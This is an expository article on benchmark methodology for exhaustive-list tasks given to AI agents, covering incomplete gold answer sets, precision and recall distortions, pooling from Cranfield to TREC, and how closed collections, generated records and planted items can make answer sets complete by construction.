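# Benchmarks whose answer sets are complete by construction: closed collections, generated records and planted items

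## Gold answer sets and why missing items distort scores

An exhaustive task asks for every item that meets a condition, rather than a single answer. People now give such tasks to AI agents, programs in which a language model searches, opens files and decides what to do next. A purchasing manager might ask an agent to list every supplier contract that expires this year. The membership rule is the condition that determines whether an item belongs on the list, in this case that the contract expires this year. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 900 web-research tasks, includes requests such as a complete list of countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%.

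Researchers measure how well agents do this work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. For an exhaustive task, they score the agent's list against a gold set, the list of items they consider correct. If the gold set is missing some correct items, an agent loses marks for finding them.

### Why omissions escape notice

If the agent's list of contracts wrongly includes one that runs until next year, the manager can open it, read the date and strike it off. But if the agent leaves out a contract that lapses in March, nothing on the list shows that it is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do.

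Gold sets have the same weakness, since somebody has to write and check them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and had language models review them. The models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as omissions. They also raised false alarms on sound keys. After the researchers subtracted these, the detection rate was 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for omissions, and the margin of error for omissions extended to zero. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar gap in medical notes. They paired each flawed note with an intact version and checked whether an AI judge scored the flawed one lower. Across eight judge designs, the success rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where chance is 0.50.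 Having the model first list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note helped it detect omissions.

It is less clear that people also overlook omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. That result may not apply to gold sets, though, because a medical note is short and a gold set may cover many thousands of documents that no reviewer will reread.

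### Precision, recall and F1

Write S for the set of items the agent returns, G for the gold set, and |S ∩ G| for the number of items in both. Three measures are standard:

Precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|

Recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Precision is the share of the returned items (S) that are in the gold set (G), and recall is the share of the gold set that the agent returned. Neither is much use alone, because an agent that returns the entire contract archive has perfect recall, and one that returns a single, clearly correct contract has perfect precision. Researchers recognized this as early as the 1950s, according to Sanderson's survey *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (2010). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower value, so a high F1 requires both to be high. It simplifies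 to 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|).

The manager cares about the true set, which contains every contract that actually expires this year. All three formulas use the gold set, G, as a stand-in for it. A correct item missing from G is called a hole.

### An example with ten holes

Suppose the true set has 40 contracts, of which the gold set lists 30. Agent A returns 36 contracts, all of them correct, and 28 of these are in the gold set. Its measured precision is 28/36, or 78%, and its measured recall is 28/30, or 93%. Its true precision is 36/36, or 100%, and its true recall is 36/40, or 90%. The benchmark counts eight of Agent A's correct contracts as false entries because the benchmark's makers overlooked them.

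Items missing from the answer set can only lower measured precision, because each one the agent finds counts as a mistake. They can push measured recall either way, because it covers only the listed items. Agent A found 93% of the listed contracts (28 of 30) and 80% of the unlisted ones (8 of 10), so its measured recall is 93% but its true recall is 90% (36 of 40). Measured recall would be right if agents found unlisted items at the same rate as listed ones. But the items the makers missed are probably harder to identify, such as a contract whose end date is in a later amendment. Agents will tend to miss those too, which makes measured recall too high.

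Now add a less thorough competitor. Agent B returns only 28 contracts, all of them in the gold set.

| | Agent A, measured | Agent A, true | Agent B, measured | Agent B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 93% | 90% | 93% | 70% |
| F1 | 85% | 95% | 97% | 82% |

The benchmark shows B about 12 points ahead on F1, when A is really about 12 points ahead. B scores higher because it stopped roughly where the makers of the gold set had stopped.

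Incomplete answer keys can also harm training when developers reward a model for agreeing with them. Chen and colleagues trained models against keys that another model had written. Even with keys that held 93% of the correct items, accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with complete keys. Some of that loss may come from wrong entries in the keys rather than missing ones.

### Searching until nothing new turns up

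The obvious way to make a gold set is to search until no new items appear. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark for web agents, assembles each set by exhaustive searching. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of tests for search agents, accepts several grounds for calling a set complete, including a document that gives the full list. Failing that, it requires a recorded search that finds no further members, and it states that this does not prove the search has exhausted the collection. For DeepSearchQA, three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer, and the team then settled the discrepancies. This should catch items that one person overlooks, but it cannot catch items that everybody overlooks.

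Careful searchers can miss most of the relevant documents and still believe they have found enough. The classic evidence is Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. Two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit used a database of just under 40,000 documents. They needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and two paralegals kept revising the searches until the lawyers stated in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the parts of the database where unretrieved relevant documents seemed most likely, and had the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from. Recall averaged 20% over 40 requests, and this is an upper limit because the unsampled parts may also have contained relevant documents.

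The software of 1985 matched words, so the searchers had to guess the wording of documents they had never seen. Present-day search engines handle this better. But the lawyers were overconfident because most of what they read was relevant, with precision averaging 79%, and they never saw the relevant documents their searches had missed. Even with better software, a search that stops turning up new items gives little evidence about what remains to be found.

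### Pooling, from Cranfield to TREC

Pooling, the other common method, combines search results from many systems. Each system submits a ranked list of documents for a question, the organisers merge the top results from each list into one pool, and human assessors judge every document in the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, although no assessor has read them.

Pooling replaced a more thorough method. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, put together 1,400 documents (titles, authors and abstracts of research papers) and 221 questions, which makes some 309,000 pairs to judge. Sanderson reports that Cleverdon's students checked every document against every question. Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, remembers instead that the team chose which documents to judge by manual searching and by following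 citations, and that people argued a good deal about how close this came to finding "all (or nearly all)" the relevant ones. So the collection that later researchers took as their model of completeness may not have been complete.

No one could repeat the exercise on a large archive. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in 1975, and it became the norm through the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. TREC usually pooled the top 100 documents from each list. By Sanderson's figures, this came to an average of 1,464 documents per question and about 75 person-days of judging a year. In one study, assessors searched a TREC collection until they could find nothing more. This took around 13 person-days and produced a gold set of comparable quality, although the study measured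 quality against TREC's own gold set.

TREC's pools missed some relevant documents. Donna Harman, who led the project, looked at the next hundred ranks and found 11% more relevant documents in one year's collection and 21% more in the following year's. She thought this acceptable, and for TREC's purpose it arguably was. The organisers wanted to know which system was better, and if the missing documents are a fair sample of the relevant ones, every system loses in proportion and the ranking stays the same. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers test this assumption. They delete from the gold set the relevant documents that only one system, or one research group, contributed, then rescore that contributor as if it had never taken part. Scores changed by 0.5 to 2.2% on average on TREC's main English collections,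 and by 6 to 8% on two cross-language collections.

An average can hide a large effect on one system that works differently from the rest. In 2005 a single run on a collection of about a million news articles found about 405 relevant documents that no other run had found. Its score would have dropped from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of almost a quarter, if it had not contributed to the pool. Buckley and colleagues traced this to the size of the collection. Most systems gave their top ranks to documents that repeated the words of the question's title. The collection held enough of these to fill the pool, so relevant documents that used different words never reached the assessors. Sanderson could find no other published case of this kind when he wrote his survey in 2010.

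Collections have kept growing, and the problem has returned in other forms. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin report in *Too many Relevants* that one TREC task of 2021 failed to produce a reliable collection because most questions had more relevant documents than the judging process could handle. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, built a search test from 63,650 passages of maternal health guidance, first pooling the top ten results from three search systems. An audit of 100 questions with a wider pool showed that the first pool held only about half of the relevant passages then known. Widening the pool raised the share to 99%, but that is a share of the relevant passages found in the two rounds of judging, so we can infer little from it about passages that none of the systems ranked highly.

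### A measurement from 2026

Pooling remains the standard method because nobody can judge every pair of question and document in a collection of millions (Otero and Parapar, 2026, *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*). Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) measured how pooling affects the rankings of current search systems in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*. They ran 11 systems on four datasets and had a language model, GPT-4.1, judge everything in the pool. The systems fell into six families: five built on different embedding models, which match texts by meaning, and one that matches keywords. In a leave-one-family-out analysis, they removed the documents that only one family had contributed, counted them as irrelevant and ranked the systems again, repeating this for each family.

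Ten pairs of systems changed places on a collection of coronavirus research, eight on a set of financial questions, one on a set of financial documents and none on a set of general-knowledge questions. The largest loss for any system was 0.055 on nDCG@10, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a system places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. The bias therefore depends heavily on the data, and leaving out a family hardly matters when the families retrieve much the same documents. These figures may well understate the bias for exhaustive tasks, since nDCG@10 covers only the top ten results. Ren considers recall the most exposed of the usual measures, because its denominator is the total number of relevant documents, which pooling gets wrong.

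Nelson and colleagues recommend judging any unjudged items that a new system returns, and report that this removed all 19 ranking errors. That result was almost guaranteed, because the judging restores labels that the analysis had removed, but the remedy is still sound. In the contract example, judging agent A's eight extra items expands the gold set to 38. A's precision rises to 100% and its recall becomes 36/38, or 95%, against 74% for B, so the two agents are ranked correctly. Both recall figures are still too high, because the gold set still lacks two contracts that neither agent returned.

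Judging by language models is cheap, but it can overrate systems that use a language model in the same way to rank their results. Otero and Parapar describe a 2024 TREC entry whose makers deliberately reordered their results with a language model prompted to judge relevance. The entry ranked 5th when a language model did the scoring and 28th when people did.

In all these methods, people or programs look for the correct items in material that already exists, and some of it goes unread. Benchmark makers can instead arrange the material so that they know the answer before anybody searches. They can limit the agent to a closed collection small enough to judge in full. They can generate records from a database whose contents they know. Or they can plant known items in a long text and ask the system to find them.

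## What it takes for an answer set to be complete by construction

In one test, Chen and colleagues showed a language model 15 English words and asked for every word that met a rule, such as containing a double letter. A program applied the same rule to all 15 words, and those that passed became the gold set. No correct word could be missing, because the program had tested every candidate. Chen and colleagues call such a set "complete by construction". More generally, a gold set is complete by construction if its completeness follows from how the makers produced the material, rather than from how thoroughly someone searched it.

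*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines completeness for large stores of facts such as Wikidata. It compares a knowledge base K with an ideal one, Kⁱ, which contains every true statement about its subject. σ(K) is the set of statements in K that meet a condition σ. K is complete for that condition if σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ), and its recall is |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|. Completeness therefore means a recall of exactly 1.

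In a benchmark, the gold set G plays the part of σ(K) and the true set T plays the part of σ(Kⁱ). If the system returns a set S and the scorer credits it with c items from the gold set, then

Measured recall = c / |G|

True recall = |S ∩ T| / |T|

Five premises together guarantee that these are equal:

1. **Boundary.** The system can reach nothing outside a known set of material.
2. **Clear rule.** The membership rule gives a yes or no for every item in the material.
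3. **Full coverage.** The makers applied the rule to every item, or they inserted every matching item and nothing else matches.
4. **Visible evidence.** The text that the system sees contains the facts on which the rule depends.
5. **Recognition.** The scorer recognises a correct item however the system words it.

The boundary and the clear rule make the true set T definite. Full coverage means that G contains exactly the items that meet the rule in the makers' version of the material. Visible evidence means that a perfect reader would pick the same items from the system's version, so G = T. Recognition means that c = |S ∩ G|. Since G = T, measured recall is then |S ∩ T| / |T|, which is the true recall. If one premise fails, measured and true recall can still agree, but only by luck.

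### Testing the premises on a folder of letters

For example, a folder might hold 50 numbered letters to a housing association. Ten are clearly complaints, and the other 40 are clearly something else, such as rent queries and thank-you notes. A clerk has read all 50 letters and written down the numbers of the ten complaints. An agent sees the same letters and has to list the number of every complaint. All five premises hold in this case. If the agent returns nine of the ten complaints, its recall is 90%.

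The collection's boundary has to match both what the question asks for and what the agent's tools can reach. Suppose the agent can also open the association's email, where it finds an eleventh complaint that is not in the gold set. The scorer marks this as an error. If the task had asked for every complaint the association received this year, the agent would be right and the gold set would be incomplete.

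*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) has separate correct answers for the full set of documents and for the part that the system has permission to read. In one task, the readable documents support going ahead cautiously with the purchase of a company, but a restricted memo reveals an uninsured liability that should block the purchase.

A language model can also answer from what it remembers from training. Without a search tool, GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the right answer 70% of the time on the questions that *CMASS* took from DeepSearchQA. The recall figure may still be arithmetically correct when this happens, but it no longer measures how well the agent searches. The invented letters avoid this problem because no model has read them before.

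**Clear rule.** Suppose one of the thank-you notes were instead a letter from a tenant who praises the plumber but adds that he came two days late. The clear-rule premise would fail, because the rule doesn't settle whether this letter counts as a complaint. An agent that returns only the ten plain complaints would have a recall of 100% if the clerk leaves the letter out of the answer set and 91% if the clerk includes it.

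Disagreements like this are common. Voorhees notes in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* that people's judgments of a document's relevance vary widely. This variation has surprisingly little effect on comparisons between systems. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees describes an experiment with three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 questions. The systems ranked much the same whichever judgments she used. But the scores themselves change with the assessor, so nobody can read 91% as the share of complaints that the agent found.

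The association could tighten the rule and count only letters that ask it to put something right. That would settle whether the plumber letter counts, but it would also narrow the task. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with Albert Einstein's hobbies. Playing the violin was one, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count. A list of only the hobbies that people pursue in a registered association could be complete, but it would leave out much of what people mean by a hobby.

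**Full coverage.** When a gold set relies on human reading, its completeness depends on the readers' accuracy. The clerk read every letter but could still have missed a complaint. If the clerk has a 3% chance of overlooking any given complaint, the chance of catching all ten is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. Chen and colleagues' program avoids this kind of error because checking a word for a double letter takes no judgment.

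An answer computed by a program can still be incomplete if an earlier step fails. *CorpusQA* (2026) extracts facts from every document in a collection into one table, computes each answer with a database query, and describes the answers as 100% accurate. The query covers every row of the table, but if the extraction step missed a fact, the answer could be incomplete. *Ko-WideSearch* instead has a second agent rebuild each list from the question alone, and requires the two lists to largely match. It calls this a proxy for completeness.

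The association could also write ten complaints itself and mix them with 40 letters from its archive. It would then know about those ten without looking for them. It would still have to check that none of the archive letters is a complaint, because any complaint among them would be an accidental match missing from the gold set. It could either read all 40 letters or replace them with text that cannot contain a complaint, such as pages from a railway timetable.

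**Visible evidence.** In Letter 23, a tenant writes about her garden for most of a page, then says in the last sentence that her heating has been off for three weeks and nobody returns her calls. The clerk read the paper original and listed it as a complaint, but the scanner cut off that sentence, so the agent leaves the letter out. This breaks the visible-evidence premise because the gold set counts the letter as a complaint based on text that isn't in the agent's folder.

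Benchmark makers can cause such losses when they shorten documents. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, re-examined a test built from excerpts of Wikipedia pages and found that the excerpts sometimes left out potentially relevant content. *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform that generates tests of agents that work with company data, checks for this. It keeps a question only if everything that affects the answer has left some trace in the data or documents available to the agent, such as a memo about a change to the database.

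The **recognition premise** fails when the scorer treats two labels for one thing as two different things. Suppose another tenant posts a complaint about the lift and hands in a second copy at the office, and the copies become letters 17 and 31. If the clerk lists only 17, an agent that lists only 31 gets no credit, even though it found the complaint. If the clerk lists both, an agent that sensibly reports the complaint once is marked as missing an item. The makers can fix this by deciding whether they are counting letters or complaints and, if complaints, by accepting either copy.

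The same problem arises when the agent writes "the Hall family's letter about the lift" and the gold set lists that letter as "17". Scales and colleagues avoided it by having the model answer with document numbers. They had first merged the excerpts from each Wikipedia page into one document, so each item had only one number. A scorer can also be too lenient and accept a vague description that fits several letters.

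The folder now holds ten plain complaints, four awkward letters and 36 others. Suppose the gold set has 13 entries: the ten plain complaints, the letter about the plumber, letter 17 and letter 23. An agent that reads the whole folder carefully might return the ten plain complaints and letter 31. Its measured recall would be 10/13, or 77%, and its precision 10/11, or 91%, although every choice was reasonable.

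### Four properties that people mistake for completeness

A gold set can be incomplete even if every entry in it is correct. Razniewski and colleagues call a knowledge base correct if K ⊆ Kⁱ, meaning that it contains nothing false. By this definition, a clerk who lists only eight of the ten complaints still has a correct list. Human raters had vetted the question-and-answer pairs used to build the QUEST-LOFT test, but Scales and colleagues found that some of the model's supposed errors appeared to be correct answers missing from the gold set.

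*The documents are sufficient to answer the question.* One letter is enough if the association asks whether anyone has complained about the lift, but a request for all complaints requires the full set. A sufficient set can be much smaller than the full one. On the questions in *CMASS* that require combining facts from several documents, GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved only 17% of the documents listed as relevant, but these supported 90% of the facts needed for the answers.

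*Anyone can repeat the test exactly.* Freezing the folder gives two agents the same letters, and lets the same agent be tested on them again next year. It also preserves any omissions from the gold set. *From Retrieval to Customer Context* (2026) compares systems on a frozen set of 9,432 pieces of public feedback about Cursor, an AI coding tool. The comparison is repeatable, but nobody independently labelled every record for its meaning, so the frozen set alone isn't enough to measure what share of the relevant feedback a system found.

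*The gold set comes from an official or expert list.* Chen and colleagues ran a version of their test with WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. WordNet omits some synonyms, so they treated the precision they measured with it as a lower bound.

An official list can also be complete for something narrower than the question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of someone who asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title, and who sees a list of titles without it. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the official index of the main track, or the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown, even if the titles are identical. For the answer to be "no", the scope of the question, S(q), must lie within the scope of the evidence,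 S(E), and the evidence must be complete for that scope. The language models they tested, from three families, often answered "no" based on partial evidence.

### The closed-world assumption

Anyone who concludes that something is false because a record does not contain it is making the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, contrasts it with the open-world assumption, under which missing facts are simply unknown. His example is an airline database. If it has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, people conclude that the flight does not make that trip. In symbols, where DB ⊬ P means that the database DB does not prove a fact P:

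If DB ⊬ P, then assume ¬P.

Reiter illustrates the difference with a database that lists four teachers and records two of them as teaching a certain student. When asked who does not teach that student, a closed-world system returns the other two, while an open-world system can't return anyone because the database might have gaps. Scoring against a gold set follows the closed-world pattern, so any letter not on the clerk's list counts as a non-complaint.

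Reiter stresses that the assumption is safe only if the record has no gaps. It can even produce contradictions. Suppose the clerk writes down only that either letter 8 or letter 9 is a complaint. The note does not prove that letter 8 is a complaint, so under the assumption it is not one, and the same reasoning applies to letter 9. Neither letter is then a complaint, which contradicts the note. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose statements never leave such a choice open. A simple list of facts meets that condition.

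Records of the real world usually have gaps. Razniewski and colleagues use a sample record of Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French ones. Under the closed-world assumption, this record implies that she was never a French citizen. The assumption works better where an official act creates both the fact and the record of it. They suggest that a university can treat its register as complete because nobody becomes a student without formally signing up.

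A table's completeness also depends on what its makers mean it to cover. Motro's *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* discusses a music database with one table of recordings and another of composers. The recordings table might cover every recording on sale, but the composers table could never include everyone who has ever composed. If its makers declare that it covers only composers whose work the Los Angeles Philharmonic is performing this season, it may well be complete.

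Benchmark makers can go a step further and invent the world that their database describes. If a company exists only in the database, its employees are exactly the people the database lists, so the closed-world assumption is true by stipulation. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) presents one such method, RIKER, which fills a database with all the entities, relationships and facts before it generates any documents.

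A sound database does not guarantee all five premises, however. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) lists three assumptions behind ordinary databases: the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist, different names refer to different individuals, and facts that cannot be derived are false. These correspond roughly to the boundary, recognition and full-coverage premises. The clear rule needs no separate assumption because a database field already holds a definite value. Visible evidence has no counterpart because a database answers queries from its own facts, whereas a system being benchmarked must recover those facts from documents.

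### What each construction secures

The table compares the three constructions on the five premises. "By design" means the construction ensures the premise, and "check" means the makers still have to verify it.

| Premise | Closed collection | Generated records | Planted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | By design for searching; check what the model remembers | By design, if the facts are invented | By design, if the system has no other source |
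| Clear rule | Check for doubtful cases | By design, if the rule uses only database fields | By design for the planted items; check the background text |
| Full coverage | Check that someone judged every document, and judged it correctly | By design for the database; check the documents for accidental matches | By design for the planted items; check the background text for accidental matches |
| Visible evidence | By design, if the judges read the same text as the system | Check that the documents state the facts in the database | By design, if each item goes in whole and nothing cuts the input |
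| Recognition | Check for duplicates and alternative names | Check for alternative wordings | Check for repeated items and alternative wordings |

With generated records, most of the remaining risk comes from turning the database into documents. RIKER does this by filling in templates, and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which uses the method, notes that no language model takes part in writing the documents. A template states the same fields every time, so the benchmark's makers can check it once. A language model would write more varied text, but the makers would have to check every document because the model could drop a fact or add one that creates an accidental match.

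Makers who plant items still have to check the background text for accidental matches, but they can limit that work by choosing text in which such matches are impossible or easy for a program to detect. A closed collection of natural documents offers no such shortcut when deciding what counts as an answer takes judgment, because somebody has to judge every document for every question. This takes an afternoon for the 50 letters, but *CMASS* has a fixed collection of 553 million documents and reports that checking them all is infeasible. At 30 seconds per document, one person would need about 2,300 working years to check them for a single question.

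## Closed document collections

A fixed document collection determines what an agent can find and lets researchers change one part of a system while keeping the rest the same. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, tested GPT-5 with two different search tools on the same 100,195 web pages. The model's accuracy was 55.9% with keyword matching and 70.1% with a tool that matches texts by meaning.

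Even in a closed collection, someone must decide which documents answer each question. One benchmark has 3,357 questions about 325,505 Wikipedia pages, or about 1.1 billion pairs to judge. That is too many for people to read, so the makers of large collections reuse existing labels: tags that other people have assigned, database metadata, the evidence behind a known answer, or lists of studies that experts have published. The completeness of the gold set then depends on how well those labels fit the question.

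### Questions built from Wikipedia categories

Wikipedia's editors file pages under categories, such as novels published in a given year or set in a given country. *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) uses these categories as labels. The researchers collected every page filed under a category or its subcategories, and combined up to three such sets with "and", "or" and "not". Crowdworkers then rewrote each combination as a natural question, such as one about 1991 novels set in Iceland. The 3,357 questions cover films, books, plants and animals, and each had between 2 and 20 answers when the researchers composed it. The agent receives the text of the pages but not their categories.

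The question is about the novels themselves, so the gold set can be incomplete. If a page describes a plot set in Reykjavik but no editor has added the Iceland category, the gold set is missing a correct answer. The gold set would be complete if the question were which pages the editors filed under both categories, because a program can look up every tag.

Combining categories makes these gaps worse. Suppose the editors have tagged 90% of the pages that belong in each category, and their omissions are independent. The gold set for a question that joins two categories with "and" then has 81% of the correct items (0.9²), and the gold set for one that joins three has 73% (0.9³). With "not", a missing tag can add a wrong item to the gold set. If a question asks for trees of the northwestern United States that don't grow in Canada, a tree that grows in both places but lacks the Canadian tag ends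 up in the gold set. Because very large categories tend to have gaps, Malaviya and colleagues limited the size of the categories they used in "not" questions.

The researchers also had crowdworkers check the answers to the film and book questions, but not the plant and animal questions, which required more scientific knowledge. The workers read each page in an answer set and rated its relevance, and the researchers dropped about 24% of the question-page pairs. This made the answer sets more accurate but no more complete, because the workers only saw pages that were already in them. The ratings also show how often the membership rule was unclear. In a pilot with 905 pairs from the film questions, all three raters agreed on whether the page was relevant for only 61.4% of the pairs.

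To see how many correct pages were missing from the gold set, Malaviya and colleagues judged a sample of their best system's apparent errors by hand. Of the pages the system returned that were not in the gold set, they judged 28.8% relevant. Nearly all of these relevant pages (97.7%) were missing because of gaps in the categories, not because a crowdworker had rejected them.

The 28.8% is a share of one system's apparent mistakes, so it does not measure what share of all correct pages is missing. It does show how far off a score can be. The system's measured precision was 16.5%. If 28.8% of the remaining 83.5% were actually correct, its true precision would be around 40%. This estimate is rough because the sample mixed errors from two stages of the system, but a correction that large could easily change which of two systems looks better.

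### Revising the answers to 100 questions

A smaller collection is easier to repair. LOFT, a suite of tests for models that can read very long inputs, includes a version of QUEST with 100 test questions and excerpts from the pages of only 328 entities (films, books, species and so on). Scales and colleagues revised its gold sets by hand. For each question, they combined the old gold answers with every answer from their own test systems. They checked these candidates against the excerpts, the full Wikipedia pages and outside sources such as the film database IMDb, and sorted them into matches, non-matches and debatable cases.

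The debatable cases no longer affect the score, whether or not a system returns them. This is a sensible way to handle an unclear membership rule, and some questions badly needed it. The revised list for the question about Swiss films about stalking has one debatable film, one non-match and no clear answer. The only answer listed for a question about speculative novels of the 2010s set in Washington state was *Seveneves*, which the reviewers rejected.

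After the revision, a model with the whole collection in its input rose from 0.28 to 0.50 on LOFT's measure, which gives credit for a question only if the system returns every gold answer. A model with a search tool rose from 0.35 to 0.55. Scales and colleagues infer that "a third or more" of the errors in the original LOFT experiments were cases where the gold answer was wrong or debatable, but their own numbers give slightly less, since about 31% of the failures disappeared for each model. Some of that improvement may have come from merging each page's excerpts into one document. Even so, a large part of the apparent model failure was probably due to faults in the answer key.

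The revision still does not make the gold sets complete, because a correct entity was never reviewed if it was missing from the old gold set and none of the test systems proposed it. Pooling has the same weakness on a larger scale. This also affects how to interpret the paper's finding that the search tool's top 40 documents include 99% of the correct answers. Many of the systems that supplied candidates used that search tool, so an answer it ranked below the top 40 was less likely to enter the revised gold set.

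The collection is small enough that the reviewers could have judged every pair of question and entity. Judging all 32,800 pairs at 30 seconds each would take about 273 hours, and the annotators for BrowseComp-Plus worked for more than 400 hours.

### Labels that a program can compute

In QUEST, the labels record one thing and the questions are about another. Questions about the record itself avoid this mismatch. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for AI agents that assist with scientific research, includes 43 paper-search queries of this kind. One requests papers from the 2024 ACL conference that cite "the transformers paper". Others nest several conditions or use negation, such as papers that do *not* cite it. For each query, the researchers wrote a program that solves it completely through the interfaces of a database of papers, and the program's output is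 the gold set. Agents may only use papers from before a cutoff date, so later publications can't make the gold set incomplete.

These gold sets are complete for what the database records. If the database missed a citation, the citing paper is missing from the answer and wrongly included in the answer to the negated query. An agent that found the citation in the paper's text would be marked wrong for a correct answer. But an agent that relies on the same database sees the same record, and if "cites" means "has a recorded citation to", the gold set is complete.

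Another 48 queries ask for one particular paper that the user half remembers, so one correct label is enough. The remaining 242, almost three quarters of the total, ask for papers by their content. Bragg and colleagues state that no full gold set exists for these. They have a language model judge each paper an agent returns, using evidence the agent supplies and a list of criteria that another model wrote. This counts the relevant papers found, but computing recall also requires the number that exist.

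They estimate the number of relevant papers by running several versions of their own search agent with a very lenient threshold, combining the results, and multiplying the count by a factor between 2 and 10, with larger factors for smaller counts. For example, if the combined results contain 20 papers and the factor is 2, the estimate is 40. An agent with 30 relevant papers among its first 40 then gets a recall of 75%. Its true recall would be 50% if the collection held 60 relevant papers, and 94% if the collection held 32.

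This is still useful for comparing agents, because every agent has the same denominator on a given query, so the one that finds more relevant papers gets the higher recall. Agents also get credit for relevant papers nobody knew about, which a fixed gold list would count as errors. But a scientist can learn very little from the 75% about how much of the literature the agent has missed.

### Verified evidence and unchecked distractors

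BrowseComp-Plus differs in that each of its 830 questions has a single short answer. The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 that are hard to answer even with the whole web available. The list of supporting documents is the exhaustive part, and Chen, Ma and colleagues also measure what share of those documents an agent retrieves.

To find that evidence, they gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages that support every clue. It failed on 124 questions, and another 137 were dropped because at least one page would not download. Fourteen university students then went through the remaining 1,005, marked the passages that justified each clue, and searched for at least 20 minutes if something was missing. They kept 830 questions. In a sample of their work, the students agreed with one another more than 80% of the time on average. Each question had 6.1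 evidence documents on average.

The collection also needed distractors, documents that resemble the evidence but don't count as evidence. To find them, the researchers used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler searches, then downloaded up to 100 Google results for each search. They don't describe checking whether these pages were irrelevant, and they acknowledge that some unlabelled pages may contain relevant information.

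Some distractors probably contain evidence for a clue, given how the researchers found them. One question asks for the title of a publication with three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The labelled evidence for the second clue is a web page with that author's biography. Another page about the same person might well mention the degree, and a search based on that clue would probably find it. The benchmark would treat that page as a distractor. An agent that read it instead of the labelled biography would have the fact it needed but score lower on recall.

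Chen, Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when they gave it all the labelled documents. The labelled documents are therefore largely sufficient to answer the questions, but other relevant documents may still be unlabelled.

Another benchmark with mined distractors shows how common such documents can be. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, studied RECOR, a set of conversations in which a model has to answer each question from documents it retrieves. Each of its 11 subjects has a closed collection of 16,000 to 121,000 documents, including distractors mined for each question. To judge whether a model was right to decline a question, researchers sometimes assume, as a shortcut, that if none of the retrieved documents is on the gold list, the answer was not there and the model should have declined.

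Kochergin and Konovalov tested this assumption on 858 questions with four search tools of increasing quality. They had a language model, phi-4, read the top five documents from each search and decide whether they supported the reference answer.

| Search tool | No gold document in the top five | Share of these cases where the answer was there anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the latest question | 72% | 28% |
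| Keywords from the whole conversation | 35% | 45% |
| Keywords from model-written expansions | 23% | 68% |
| The same, plus matching by meaning | 18% | 72% |

When nothing the best tool found matched the gold list, the list was usually incomplete. A lenient judge could produce a similar pattern, so the researchers checked phi-4's labels in several ways. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 250 of the cases without knowing their tool or gold label. By its labels, the share of "no gold" cases in which the answer was absent fell from 70% with the weakest tool to 21% with the strongest. Phi-4's labels gave 68% and 10%. Another check showed that the answers were in the text. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered the questions with the first three tools. Where phi-4 had found the answer in unlabelled documents, Qwen3-4B answered 62 to 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% when it had no documents.

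Most of them were in places where a fact is likely to recur. With the third tool, 41% of these answers came from a distractor mined for the same question, 19% from a gold document for another question in the conversation, 14% from a near-copy of a gold document and 13% from another part of the same page. A labeller who marks one passage per fact misses all of these. On MTRAG, which has human labels and no mined distractors, the assumption also became less reliable as search improved, but it fell less, from 72% to 50%.

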